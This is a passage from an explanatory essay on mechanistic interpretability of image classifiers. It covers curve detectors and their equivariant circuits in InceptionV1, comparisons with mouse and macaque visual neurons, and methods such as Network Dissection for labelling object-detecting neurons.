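| Straight line | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bowl | 0 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

With the positive weights alone, the responses would have been 12, 2 and 1. The negative weights reduce the response to the arch by a quarter but remove the responses to the other two shapes. The echo of the early detectors disappears in the same way between 3a and 3b of InceptionV1. An arch that stops before the right-hand position would produce a response of 6, just as imperfect curves excite 3b:379 less than complete ones.

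The toy detector is too strict about straight lines, since the real neurons respond partially to a straight edge close to their preferred orientation. One likely reason is that they also have positive weights from line detectors, which the example leaves out. The example also reduces each grid to three equal weights, while the real detector adds up inputs from many positions and many early detectors with slightly different orientations.

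### One circuit in ten orientations

When researchers compare the grids of differently oriented curve detectors, they find the same pattern turned by the corresponding angle. The name for this symmetry is equivariance. A function f is equivariant if it makes no difference whether one transforms the input first or the output afterwards:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

For the curve family, x is an image patch, f(x) is the list of the ten neurons' activations, and g is a rotation by one step. Rotating the patch by one step should move every activation one place along the list. If a curve produces the activations 7, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, the same curve rotated by a tenth of a turn should produce 2, 7, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The real family does this only roughly, because its ten orientations are unevenly spaced and leave gaps.

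The corresponding statement about weights is

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

Here T replaces a neuron with its rotated counterpart. If the grid of weights from an early arch detector to a late arch detector is rotated by 180 degrees, it matches the grid from an early bowl detector to a late bowl detector. Olah and colleagues show the connections between four early and four late curve detectors, spaced 90 degrees apart. The early detector with the same orientation excites each late detector, the one with the opposite orientation inhibits it, and the grids rotate as expected. The article notes that these four have unusually clean weights and even spacing, so the picture shows the pattern at its clearest.

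Convolution makes InceptionV1 use the same weights at every position in the image. Nothing in the network's design makes it reuse them at different angles, so the rotated copies emerged in training. A line looks the same after half a turn, so line detectors need to cover only 180 degrees, while curve detectors need to cover all 360.

Equivariance makes the network much easier to understand. Someone who understands one curve detector more or less understands the other nine, and many of the neurons that feed them also come in rotated copies. Shah estimates that this reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50. But a reader who treats a neuron as just another copy could miss an exception in its wiring.

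Olah and colleagues also tested whether they had identified these families correctly. They trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to respond the same way regardless of rotation. They didn't tune this network, and it classified photographs very badly, but its layer 3b still contained families that resembled those of InceptionV1, including detectors for curves, boundaries and parted fur. The group regarded this as a successful prediction. It was a fairly safe prediction, since the new network had a similar layout and learned from the same photographs, but it could have failed if, for instance, the families had depended on accidents in the original network's training.

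### A network with weights set by hand

The patterns a reader finds in a large set of weights may play no real part in the computation. But if the rule about tangents and opposites is correct and complete enough, someone who knows only that rule should be able to write weights that detect curves.

Cammarata and Goh describe a network of this kind in *Curve Circuits*. Olah made the first version and Cammarata expanded it for the article. They approached it as a clean-room reimplementation, which in software engineering means a program written from a description of another program without looking at its code. According to the Alignment Newsletter, one author set the weights without looking at the original network. Olah adds in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a talk, that the network had hundreds of neurons across five layers and that a small Python program filled in their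 weights.

A small program sets the circuit's roughly 50,000 parameters. Someone who adjusted that many numbers freely could imitate almost any behaviour without understanding it, but a small program has to generate most of them from general rules, such as placing positive weights along a tangent and rotating the pattern for the next neuron. The network's success is therefore evidence for those rules.

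When the group compared the two sets of neurons on drawn curves, their responses roughly agreed. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues say that the hand-set weights "significantly mimic the original curve detectors", which is a weaker claim than saying they match exactly.

Shah notes that the hand-made detectors were less robust than InceptionV1's neurons to changes in colour and texture, and this was their main shortfall. Cammarata's study of the early layers gives some idea of what was missing. He found that shape neurons gradually incorporate more sophisticated neurons for texture and for what the group calls cosmetic properties. The hand-set network thus reproduces the geometry of curve detection but not everything that makes it work on photographs. *Image Model Interpretability*, a list of open research problems, includes the question of how well people can hand-code curve detectors and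 whether they can include colour.

A more demanding test than showing the artificial neurons drawn curves would be to substitute them for the learned curve detectors in InceptionV1 and measure how many photographs the network still classified correctly. The result would depend on everything the learned neurons do that the artificial ones don't, including any function besides detecting curves.

### What later layers do with the curves

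The next layer, 4a, uses the curve detectors to build detectors for more complex shapes, including circles, spirals and curved surfaces in three dimensions. The circle detectors are the easiest to follow. A large circle detector has positive weights from the curve detectors where each piece of a circle belongs, with arches at the top, bowls at the bottom and the other orientations in between. Rotating the image moves the excitation from one curve detector to the next, but the total stays about the same. The circle detector is therefore invariant to rotation, although all its inputs depend on orientation.

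Another group of neurons, which the researchers call evolute detectors, uses the same curve detectors but with the curves facing away from the middle, so the bowl is at the top and the arch at the bottom. Olah and colleagues found these arrangements at several scales. Tiny curves form a small circle detector in 3a, the curves of 3a form a medium-sized evolute detector in 3b, and the curves of 3b form large detectors of both kinds in 4a.

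These connections provide evidence that response tests can't. If 3b:379 had responded to drawn curves exactly as it did, but its largest weights had come from detectors for the numerals on a clock, we would suspect that it had a second function the drawings hadn't revealed. If the neurons in 4a had taken equal input from all ten curve detectors at every position, each detector's preferred orientation would have been real but irrelevant to the next layer. Instead, the group found that the weights into later neurons match each orientation to its position on a circle. It is hard to see why training would produce this arrangement if the curve detectors were tracking colour, texture or clocks.

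How later neurons use a curve detector is, in one respect, weaker evidence than how earlier neurons build it. Researchers can trace a curve detector's inputs back to pixels within a few layers, but they named the neurons in 4a from visualizations and photographs. If "circle detector" is the wrong name for a neuron, its weights are weaker evidence about curves.

Neuron 4a:406 first appeared to detect upward-facing curves, with confusing extra responses at two other angles. Photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, and Cammarata and colleagues concluded that it is better described as a detector for a circle tilted in space. They cite it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be, because the network is moving from abstract shapes to objects at this depth, and choosing between the two descriptions is a matter of judgement.

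### Curve neurons in a single branch

The curve detectors of 3b are also grouped together in the network's structure. InceptionV1 has nine sets of four parallel branches. Each branch is a sequence of layers that has no access to the information in the other branches until the network joins their outputs. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) report that neurons with related functions tend to be in the same branch. In 3b, for example, all 30 curve-related features are in the five-by-five branch, according to a summary of the article in Dynamically Typed. This branch contains a fifth of the layer's neurons, so the chance of all 30 being there would be about one in a billion trillion if they were placed independently and at random.

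Filter size may explain some of this, since a filter that covers more of the image is better suited to large curves. But Voss and colleagues also found specialization in other kinds of network, including some without explicit branches. They suspect a feedback loop during training. Once the early part of a branch contains features useful for building curves, the later part has an advantage in building them, which favours more such features in the early part.

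The pattern seems to continue in deeper layers. The five-by-five branch of 4a contains many neurons for three-dimensional shape. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) examined layers 4a to 4e with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few learned directions. He gives examples of specialization in the five-by-five branch of every layer and in one of the one-by-one branches, and argues that similar features appear in branches with the same filter size across layers.

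The whole family of curve detectors ended up in the same branch, even though the researchers did not choose which branch each neuron would occupy. This suggests that the family reflects something real about the network, rather than a grouping that people imposed when they sorted the neurons after looking at pictures of them.

### The weights nobody has explained

The account so far rests on the largest weights. Each 3b curve detector has 25 expanded weights from each of the 256 neurons in 3a, or 6,400 in all, and most are small. *Visualizing Weights* says that its usual approach is to start with the largest weights and that examining the rest soon becomes impractical. It does not determine how much of the explanation depends on the small weights, but says that a very important part might.

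Small weights can matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a neuron has ten large weights of 0.5 and 6,000 small ones of either +0.01 or −0.01, and an image activates all ten inputs with large weights and 600 of the others, each at a value of 1. The large weights contribute 5. If the signs of the small weights are random, their contributions mostly cancel and typically leave about 0.24 (0.01 times the square root of 600). But if an unusual image activates 600 inputs whose small weights are all positive, they contribute 6, more than the large weights do. Someone who looked only at the largest weights, or at the small ones one at a time, would miss this second trigger.

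Nobody has shown that 3b:379 has a trigger of this kind. But it fires for many photographs in which the human labeller saw no suitable curve, and the small weights are an obvious place to look for the cause. Olah estimated in his slides that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage of the early layers, so some of the small weights come from neurons that have no reliable name.

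Researchers can use non-negative matrix factorization to compress the weights into a few components, which often explain most of the variation. But a component may mix unrelated inputs, and the compression is likely to discard the irregular small weights in question. Researchers could also train networks to have fewer connections, though conclusions about such a network might not apply to InceptionV1. A more direct experiment would be to set the small weights of 3b:379 to zero and run the labelled photographs through the network again. If the unexplained responses disappeared while the responses to curves remained, the small weights would be the source of the unexplained responses.

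## Curve detectors in other networks and in the visual cortex

The evidence so far comes from one network, so curve detectors could be an accident of its design or training. Olah and colleagues proposed instead that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks, a hypothesis they call universality. If it is false, researchers can still study a few important networks one at a time, but in the months they spent on 3b:379 they learned little about any network except InceptionV1. If it is true in the strongest sense, Olah and colleagues imagine that researchers could fill in a kind of periodic table of visual features across models.

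### Other image classifiers

Olah and colleagues report finding curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. Their essay shows examples from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, a network whose layers add their output to their input. They also saw a couple of low-level features recur in InceptionV3, in networks trained on Places365 scenes, and in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch on ImageNet.

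They called this evidence "anecdotal" and said they had not invested enough in comparing networks to give confident answers. They said better evidence would require characterising several features thoroughly and showing that these same features, rather than merely correlated ones, form in many networks. Researchers would then have to find the same pattern of weights between the features in each network.

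The easiest way to compare two networks is to run the same photographs through both and look for pairs of neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Earlier studies had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but Olah and colleagues point out that a detector for fur texture and a sophisticated detector for dog bodies could also be highly correlated. Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 photographs, the fur detector fires for 100 dogs and 10 rugs, while the body detector fires only for the same 100 dogs. The correlation between the two is about 0.95, although the fur detector does not detect bodies. A photograph of a shorn dog would distinguish the two detectors, but ImageNet may contain very few.

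Correlation can also miss a real match. If another network had ten curve detectors whose preferred orientations fell halfway between those of InceptionV1's detectors, none of them would have an exact match, even though the two families served the same function. A fair comparison therefore has to cover whole families and how each network builds them.

### High-low frequency detectors

The OpenAI group made a similar comparison for the neurons that had puzzled it at first, which respond to fine detail next to a smooth area. The group named them high-low frequency detectors because brightness alternates quickly across fine detail, giving it a high spatial frequency, while a smooth area has a low one. InceptionV1 has 15 of them in layer 3a. They respond to sharp objects against blurred backgrounds, but also to the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen and to the text of a watermark.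 They therefore detect the change in detail itself, which often but not always marks the edge of an object.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* traces all 15 neurons to the same two groups of neurons in conv2d2, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones. A detector for fine detail on the left takes excitation from the fine group on the left and inhibition from it on the right, and the coarse group has the opposite arrangement. In simplified form:

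response = max(0, F_left − F_right + C_right − C_left)

Here F and C are the activities of the fine and coarse groups on each side. Suppose fur gives F = 3 and C = 0, and a blurred lawn gives F = 0 and C = 3. Fur on the left and lawn on the right then produce 6, while fur on both sides produces 0. Swapping the fur and the lawn gives −6, which ReLU changes to 0. Rotating the arrangement gives a detector for another orientation.

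The group found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. In these networks and InceptionV1, the neurons are between 29% and 33% of the way from the first layer to the last, and in each network they form a family that covers every orientation. When the group factorised the weights leading into these neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, it recovered the same two components, one fine and one coarse. InceptionV1 has a bottleneck just before layer 3a that might have produced this split by itself, but the group recovered similar components in models without that bottleneck.

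This comes much closer to the standard that Olah and colleagues had set than the pictures of curve detectors do, since it matches both the feature and the weights. The evidence is thinner for other training data. The group reports only three candidate neurons in an AlexNet trained on Places. The full families all come from networks trained on ImageNet, and photographers tend to focus on the subject and blur the background. These detectors might be much less useful in a network trained on images with everything in focus.

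### A prediction about brains

Neuroscientists already believed that the visual cortex contained curve detectors, so these could not provide a very surprising test of universality between networks and brains. High-low frequency detectors could provide a more surprising test. Some neuroscientists suggested to Olah and colleagues that researchers might find these detectors first in artificial networks and only later in animals. Olah and colleagues wrote that a successful prediction of this kind would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality.

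Ding, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, found neurons that come close to fulfilling it. They recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process input from the eyes, while awake mice viewed 5,100 photographs from ImageNet. They then trained a small convolutional network, known as a digital twin, to predict how each neuron would respond to any image. For photographs not used in training, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71, after a correction for noise in the recordings.

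The method does not assume that a neuron detects any particular feature. For each neuron, Ding and colleagues first generated the image that produced the model's strongest response. They then generated 20 more images that were as different from each other as possible while producing at least 85% of that response. The diversity term in feature visualization works in much the same way. The next day they showed images made this way to the same mice, and the real neurons responded about as strongly as they did to the first image.

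For some neurons, the 20 images were nearly identical. For others, the images had stripes that kept their orientation but shifted sideways, as neuroscientists had known since the 1960s. But for many neurons, the images had two distinct parts, a fine texture that could shift freely and a coarse pattern that had to stay in place. In the images that strongly excited these neurons, the division between the parts tended to follow the boundary of an object. The journal version, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), reports the same two-part structure. In a University of Göttingen press release, Andreas Tolias of Stanford, who worked on the study, contrasts these neurons with classic V1 cells, which respond to edges defined by brightness.

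The guess turned out fairly well, though the match is not exact. The mouse neurons need a specific texture on one side and a specific pattern on the other, whereas the network's detectors seem to accept fine and coarse detail more generally. But Ding and colleagues report that similar two-part patterns strongly excite some units in artificial networks. In a data set that combines recordings with a map of the connections between cells, they also found that neurons tolerated more variation in the image than the neurons that fed them did. This resembles how InceptionV1 combines curve detectors, which are sensitive to rotation, into circle detectors, which are not.

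### Curvature in area V4

The best-known evidence for curve-detecting cells comes from V4, an area of the macaque brain about halfway along the pathway for recognising objects. Pasupathy and Connor (2001) recorded the responses of 109 V4 neurons to 362 images of simple closed shapes. The images showed 51 shapes, most of them at several rotations. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) later gave the same images to AlexNet in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*.

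Both studies describe a neuron's preference with two properties of each point on a shape's outline. One is its curvature c, which is negative for a dent and close to 1 for a sharp point. The other is its angular position a, the direction in which the point lies from the centre of the shape. The model values each point as

v(c, a) = exp(−(c − μc)² / 2σc²) · exp(−(a − μa)² / 2σa²)

Here μc and μa are the curvature and position that the neuron prefers, and σc and σa describe how broadly it is tuned around them. One V4 neuron responded most to sharp points on the left of a shape, with μa = 180 degrees and σa = 23 degrees. An equally sharp point 46 degrees further around the shape has a value of exp(−2), or about 0.14.

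The V4 neuron prefers a particular curvature, while InceptionV1's 3b:379 accepts a wide range of radii. The V4 neuron's modelled response also depends on the shape as a whole. The top of a ball and the underside of a stone bridge both have an arch-shaped outline, so a curve detector that largely ignores colour and fill should respond to both. In the V4 model, the first is a bulge at the top of a shape and the second is a dent at the bottom, so a neuron tuned to one need not respond to the other. Olah and colleagues say that curve detectors are also believed to exist in biological networks, but the term covers at least two kinds of neuron.

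Pospisil and colleagues tested 22,096 units of AlexNet and found many that fitted the V4 model well. In an untrained AlexNet with random weights, only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5 with the model, and none reached the upper range found in V4 or the trained network. When they shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, the correlations fell almost to zero. The fit therefore depends on training, and the model cannot fit just any set of responses this well.

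Despite these results, tests with shifted shapes suggest that AlexNet's early layers do not contain equivalents of V4 neurons. For one recorded V4 neuron, the relative strength of the responses to a set of shapes hardly changed when the experimenters shifted the shapes by a sixth of the receptive field (the correlation was 0.97). Unit 113 in AlexNet's second convolutional layer had fitted the model about as well as the best V4 neurons, and it appeared to prefer sharp points at the upper left. After a shift of 13 pixels, it still responded at 87% of its maximum overall, but its ranking of the shapes bore almost no relation to the original one. Tests with photographs showed that the unit responds to lines at one orientation, and it had favoured the pointed shapes because they have long edges in that direction. Another V4-like unit in the same layer responded to textures, such as that of a bedspread,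 as readily as to the edges of objects.

In AlexNet's third to fifth convolutional layers, more of the V4-like units seem to respond to the edges of objects. One responds to the rounded lower edge of light objects, especially dogs' paws. Units tolerate shifts in position as well as typical V4 neurons do only in the last four of the eight layers, where other properties matter more. The most V4-like unit, in the second-to-last layer, responds best to starfish and to upright ears like a rabbit's. For the ten most V4-like units in that layer, the best photograph produced a response four to five times as strong as the best shape, on average. Pospisil and colleagues suggest that shape is only one of several properties that drive these deep units, along with colour and texture. The result illustrates the problem with correlated units, since three quite different mechanisms (a line detector, a V4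 neuron and something like an ear detector) can all pass the same test with 362 shapes.

### Small models of V4 neurons

Researchers can settle such questions for an artificial neuron by reading the weights. They cannot do this for a monkey's neuron, but they can read the weights of a model that imitates it, if the model is small enough. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon, Princeton and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory compressed a model with 60 million parameters into models 5,000 times smaller, with comparable accuracy.

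In the preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) trained the large model on V4 recordings from three monkeys, and it explained about 60% of the variation in the neurons' responses. For each neuron, they then trained a smaller network to imitate the large model's predictions for 12 million photographs, and removed the filters that contributed least. The resulting models had a median of 164 filters and explained about 55% of the variation, compared with about 45% for features taken directly from ResNet50, an image classifier.

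Cowley and colleagues also tested the small models on the animals. They generated images to excite each model and showed them to the monkeys in later sessions, where the monkeys' neurons responded about 2.5 times as strongly as to ordinary photographs. They also made slight changes to photographs, choosing those that the models predicted would affect the neurons most. The versions looked much alike to a person, but some changes raised the neurons' responses by 84% on average and others lowered them by 33%. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are similarly fragile, so fragility alone is a poor reason to deny that a neuron detects something. The comparison is loose, however, because the monkey experiment altered whole photographs while the tests on 3b:379 made small changes to drawn curves.

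One of the compact models responds to small dots. Cowley and colleagues traced this preference mainly to six filters in its third layer. Four respond to the curved corners of a dot, and two inhibit the model when they detect long edges. The corners of a small dot are so close together that the four filters' signals overlap and add up. In a large dot, they are too far apart for this to happen, and the long edges also trigger the inhibition. InceptionV1's circle detectors work in much the same way. This mechanism is still a hypothesis in the monkey, and testing it would require examining the cells that provide input to a real dot-selective neuron.

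The compact models of different V4 neurons have similar filters in their first three layers and diverge sharply after that. Cowley and colleagues therefore built a single model in which all the neurons share the first three layers. Ten filters in each of these layers were enough to predict the neurons better than ResNet50 features did, and accuracy began to level off at around 50. According to ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain’s Visual Neurons Actually Work*, the published study needed about five shared filters for V1 and sixty for the inferotemporal cortex. If a small set of simple filters can be used to model so many different neurons, it is less surprising that separate networks develop similar early layers. The finding also suggests that universality may be weaker in later layers, where each neuron combines the shared filters differently. However, some of the similarity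 could come from the method, since all the compact models learned from the same large model.

### Putting monkey neurons into words

A meaningful feature has to respond to a property that people can describe. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ordinary-language descriptions can capture what neurons in the monkey visual cortex respond to. It uses digital twins of 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4.

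For each neuron, they ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twin and took the 15 that it predicted would excite the neuron most. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model that also accepts images, wrote a detailed caption for each photograph and summarised what the 15 captions had in common, for instance a glossy, dark, round form with a bright highlight. It then turned this summary into several prompts for an image generator, Imagen 4.0. Because the descriptions often didn't specify where a feature should be, they searched over rotations, sizes and positions to adjust each new image to suit the neuron. Finally, the twin predicted the neuron's response.

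The last column of the table gives the results when Lad and colleagues applied the same search to random photographs.

| Area and target | Neurons that reached the target | With random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, above the 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0% |
| V1, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, above the 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |

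The percentiles refer to the predicted responses to the ImageNet photographs. For neurons with enough baseline activity to suppress, the language model also described the photographs that excited them least. Images made from these descriptions pushed the responses of 97.6% of such neurons in V4 below the 5th percentile, but only 56.6% in V1.

All the responses in these results are the twins' predictions, because no monkey saw the generated images. Lad and colleagues say that tests on animals are an essential next step. They kept only neurons that the twins predicted well, which left 84% of the recorded neurons in V1 and 52% in V4. If the excluded V4 neurons were hard to predict because their preferences are complicated, they may also be the hardest to describe.

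The target is also easier to reach than it sounds, because an image can pass the 95th percentile of 1.2 million photographs even if almost 60,000 of them excite the neuron more. A neuron counts as a success if its single best image passes. InceptionV1 neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to both cats and cars. A description that mentioned only cat faces would probably produce images that excite it strongly, and the neuron would pass. The experiment is good evidence that people can describe something that excites most of these modelled neurons, but it does not test whether the descriptions cover everything that excites them.

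### What a match can show

Lad and colleagues raise a further problem, which affects many comparisons between brains and networks. Their V4 twins predict the neurons' responses from the features of a ResNet50 already trained to classify photographs. The captioning model, the image generator and the 1.2 million photographs also draw on ImageNet or similar images. Every part of this system can more easily represent features that are common in ImageNet, so some of the agreement may come from this overlap. The overlap can't explain all of the agreement, because the random photographs went through the same twins and did far worse, but it is still unclear whether the descriptions would work for other kinds of image. Ding and colleagues' result depends less on image classifiers because they fitted their network to recordings from mice and then checked its predictions on the animals, although they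 too used ImageNet photographs for the recordings.

Finding a similar cell in the brain does not prove that an artificial neuron's label is accurate. Neuroscientists identify curve cells with drawings, photographs and tuning curves, the same methods that Olah and colleagues borrowed, and researchers using them can miss a second trigger in a monkey as easily as in a network. A similar cell in V4 would not explain why 3b:379 fires on some photographs without an obvious curve.

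Finding the same feature in a brain and a trained network suggests that it is useful for seeing, since evolution and training are unlikely to have both produced it by chance. How much the match reveals about the feature's purpose depends on the brain area. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares 23 convolutional networks trained for different tasks, from recognising objects to judging three-dimensional layout. Networks trained to classify what an image shows predicted V4 neurons best, although other tasks captured some aspects of the responses that single classification tasks missed. For V1, the choice of task made less difference. Many visual tasks evidently lead to similar edge detectors, so finding them in both a brain and a classifier is weak evidence of what either uses them for. A match in V4 is more informative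 because fewer kinds of training produce it.

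## Eye, head and car detectors in deeper layers

Most of the evidence about neurons that detect whole objects, or parts such as eyes and heads, comes from labelled photographs, because objects are harder to draw than curves.

### Object neurons in a network trained on scenes

Neurons that detect dogs are unsurprising in a network trained to name dogs. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) looked for object neurons in a network whose training labels named only scenes. They compared two copies of AlexNet, one trained on ImageNet's thousand categories and the other on 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, from the Places collection.

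"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" first tested which parts of a photograph a scene-recognition network needed. The test repeatedly removed the object or surface that mattered least to the score for the correct scene, and stopped when the network gave a wrong answer. The bed remained in 87% of bedroom photographs, but a wall remained in only 28%. The network therefore seems to recognise many scenes by their objects, although this doesn't show that any single neuron responds to beds.

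"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" took the photographs that activated each neuron most and covered one small square at a time, making about 5,000 altered copies of each. If covering a square changed the activation a lot, that spot mattered to the neuron. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, the region that mattered was about 72 pixels wide on average, compared with a receptive field of 195 pixels.

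Paid workers then looked at the 60 images that excited each neuron most, with these regions highlighted. They described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that didn't fit it, and classified the theme, for example as a colour, texture, object part or object. The share of images that fit is the neuron's precision. In each layer, about 60% of neurons had a precision above 75%. Colours and simple elements were the most common themes in early layers, while objects and scenes became more common in later ones.

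The last convolutional layer of the scene network had 15 neurons for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, each of which responded most strongly to a different type of lamp. The ImageNet network had 15 neurons for dogs and several more for dogs' legs and bodies. In the scene network, the number of neurons for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54). This suggests that training produced these neurons because they helped classify scenes. But 115 of the layer's 256 neurons did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that the network also relied on textures or parts.

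The precision figures have two weaknesses. The same worker chose the theme and judged whether the images fitted it, so the worker could pick a theme that suited most of them. The figures also cover only the 60 strongest responses, so a "lamp neuron" could fail to respond to most lamps and still have a precision of 100%.

### Scoring neurons against labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers' free descriptions with a fixed list of 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to parts, objects and scenes. They assembled a collection of photographs with labels for these concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. Their method has four steps:

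1. Run all the photographs through the network and find the threshold that the neuron's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge the neuron's grid of activations to the size of the photograph and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels form the neuron's mask.
3. Measure how well the mask overlaps with the region labelled as each concept.
4. Give the neuron the name of the best-matching concept, and count it as a detector if the score is above 0.04.

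The score is called intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Here M_k(x) is the mask of neuron k on photograph x, L_c(x) is the region labelled as concept c, and the sums are over the photographs. The numerator is the number of pixels in both the mask and the labelled region, and the denominator is the number in at least one of them.

Suppose a neuron's masks and the lamps in the photographs each cover 1,000 pixels in total. If they share 200 pixels, their union has 1,800 and the score is 0.11. An overlap of 77 pixels is enough to pass the threshold of 0.04, so more than 90% of the area where the neuron fires strongly can lie outside the lamps. This is still far better than chance, since a randomly placed mask that covers 0.5% of all pixels would overlap about five lamp pixels and score 0.0025. However, the best of 1,197 chance scores would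 be higher than a typical one.

A neuron can match a concept well and still score low, because the mask has a fixed size. If a concept fills 5% of all pixels and the mask covers 0.5%, the score can't exceed 0.1, even when the mask lies entirely inside the concept.

According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 81 of the 256 neurons (32%) in AlexNet's last convolutional layer qualified as object detectors when the network was trained on 365 kinds of scene. They covered 40 different objects. When the network was trained on ImageNet, 49 neurons (19%) qualified, covering 21 objects. These counts exclude neurons that matched a part, texture or colour. The matches seem to depend on the individual neurons, since the number of matched concepts fell by 80% when Bau and colleagues replaced the neurons with random mixtures of the originals.

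*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports that human raters found a valid description for 194 of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, including 114 for objects and 16 for object parts. For these 194 neurons, raters accepted the human descriptions 91% of the time and the automatic labels 71% of the time. Some of the gap arises because the automatic labels come from a fixed list, so a neuron that responds to something missing from the list can't score well, even if people could easily describe it.

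Even a good score doesn't show that the object causes the response. On the project page, Bau and colleagues list neuron 759 in layer 4e of a scene-trained InceptionV1 as an airplane detector with a score of 0.144, more than three times the threshold. Zhou and colleagues note that the same neuron fires for "white ellipsoids and jets". The neuron may therefore respond to a pale, rounded, elongated shape, which most airplanes have.

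### The dog-head circuit

A neuron's weights can show whether it requires an object's parts to be in the right arrangement. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues trace how a group of neurons in InceptionV1 detects dog heads across four layers. The network builds its dog-head detectors from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues.

For three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. At each step, neurons in one pathway excite the next neurons in the same pathway and inhibit their counterparts in the other. The network then combines the pathways in neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

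A simplified version has two inputs, l for evidence of a left-facing head and r for evidence of a right-facing one:

head = max(0, l − r) + max(0, r − l)

A left-facing head with l = 5 and r = 1 gives 4 + 0 = 4, and its mirror image gives 0 + 4 = 4. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts with equal evidence for both directions, such as l = r = 3, gives 0. The complex Gabors described earlier combine two opposite edge filters in the same way. The real circuit is less strict, because some parts of the head also influence the later neurons through connections that bypass the two pathways.

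The positions of the weights also matter. Some neurons respond to a head together with a neck, but only when the head is on the side where it should be. In the step that unites the pathways, the excitatory weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts of both end up at the same point.

Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced this circuit, because the network could have detected dogs more simply by adding up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they appeared. A neuron that tracked only fur would not need separate left and right pathways. The circuit is therefore better evidence for a head detector than a collection of dog photographs would be, provided that the neurons at its start respond to eyes and snouts. If an "eye" neuron fires for any dark round spot, the circuit may instead detect a certain arrangement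 of spots and fur.

### Windows above wheels

Layer 4c contains a neuron that Olah and colleagues describe as a car detector. It takes input from neurons for windows and wheels in the layers below, with positive weights for windows at the top of the filter and wheels at the bottom.

Suppose a car detector has a weight of +1 from window neurons in the upper half and wheel neurons in the lower half, and a weight of −1 from each when their positions are swapped. If a car's windows and wheels each produce an activation of 3, an upright car gives 3 + 3 = 6. An upside-down car gives −6, which ReLU changes to 0. A row of parked bicycles, with wheels in the lower half and no windows, gives 3, so the neuron would respond half as strongly as it does to an upright car.

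Researchers could test this account by turning photographs of cars upside down or by moving the wheels above the windows. A neuron that responded to tyre texture, as in Geirhos's example, would respond almost the same way to the altered photographs. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly seem to detect dogs.

There is much less evidence for the deeper neurons than for the curve detectors. For the dog-head neuron, Olah and colleagues used feature visualization, photographs and the weights, and they suggest using a three-dimensional model to produce heads at many angles. They argue that visualization and photographs together already make a strong case. But in *Zoom In* they did not label photographs from the whole range of activation, as Cammarata and colleagues did for 3b:379, or measure how much of the dog-head neuron's activity comes from heads or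 how much of the car neuron's comes from cars. The essay also contains no hand-written version of the circuits. They planned to test their account of the dog-head circuit later by editing the weights to see whether the two pathways have the effect the diagram suggests.

### Misses and false alarms

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, concluded that convolutional networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, the layers between the input and the output. They recorded how over 5,000 neurons in AlexNet responded to 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. The neurons were in the last convolutional layer and the next two layers, fc6 and fc7, where each neuron takes input from the whole image and outputs one number.

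They compared several measures of how selective a neuron is for a category:

- Precision is the share of images above a threshold that belong to the category. Following the approach of 2014, Gale and colleagues used the 60 strongest images.
- Recall, or the hit rate, is the share of the category's images that are above the threshold. The rest are misses.
- Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) compares the neuron's average activation for the category, μ_A, with its average for all other images, μ_rest, as (μ_A − μ_rest) / (μ_A + μ_rest).
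- Informedness is recall minus the share of all other images that are above the threshold. Gale and colleagues chose the category and threshold that gave each neuron its highest value.

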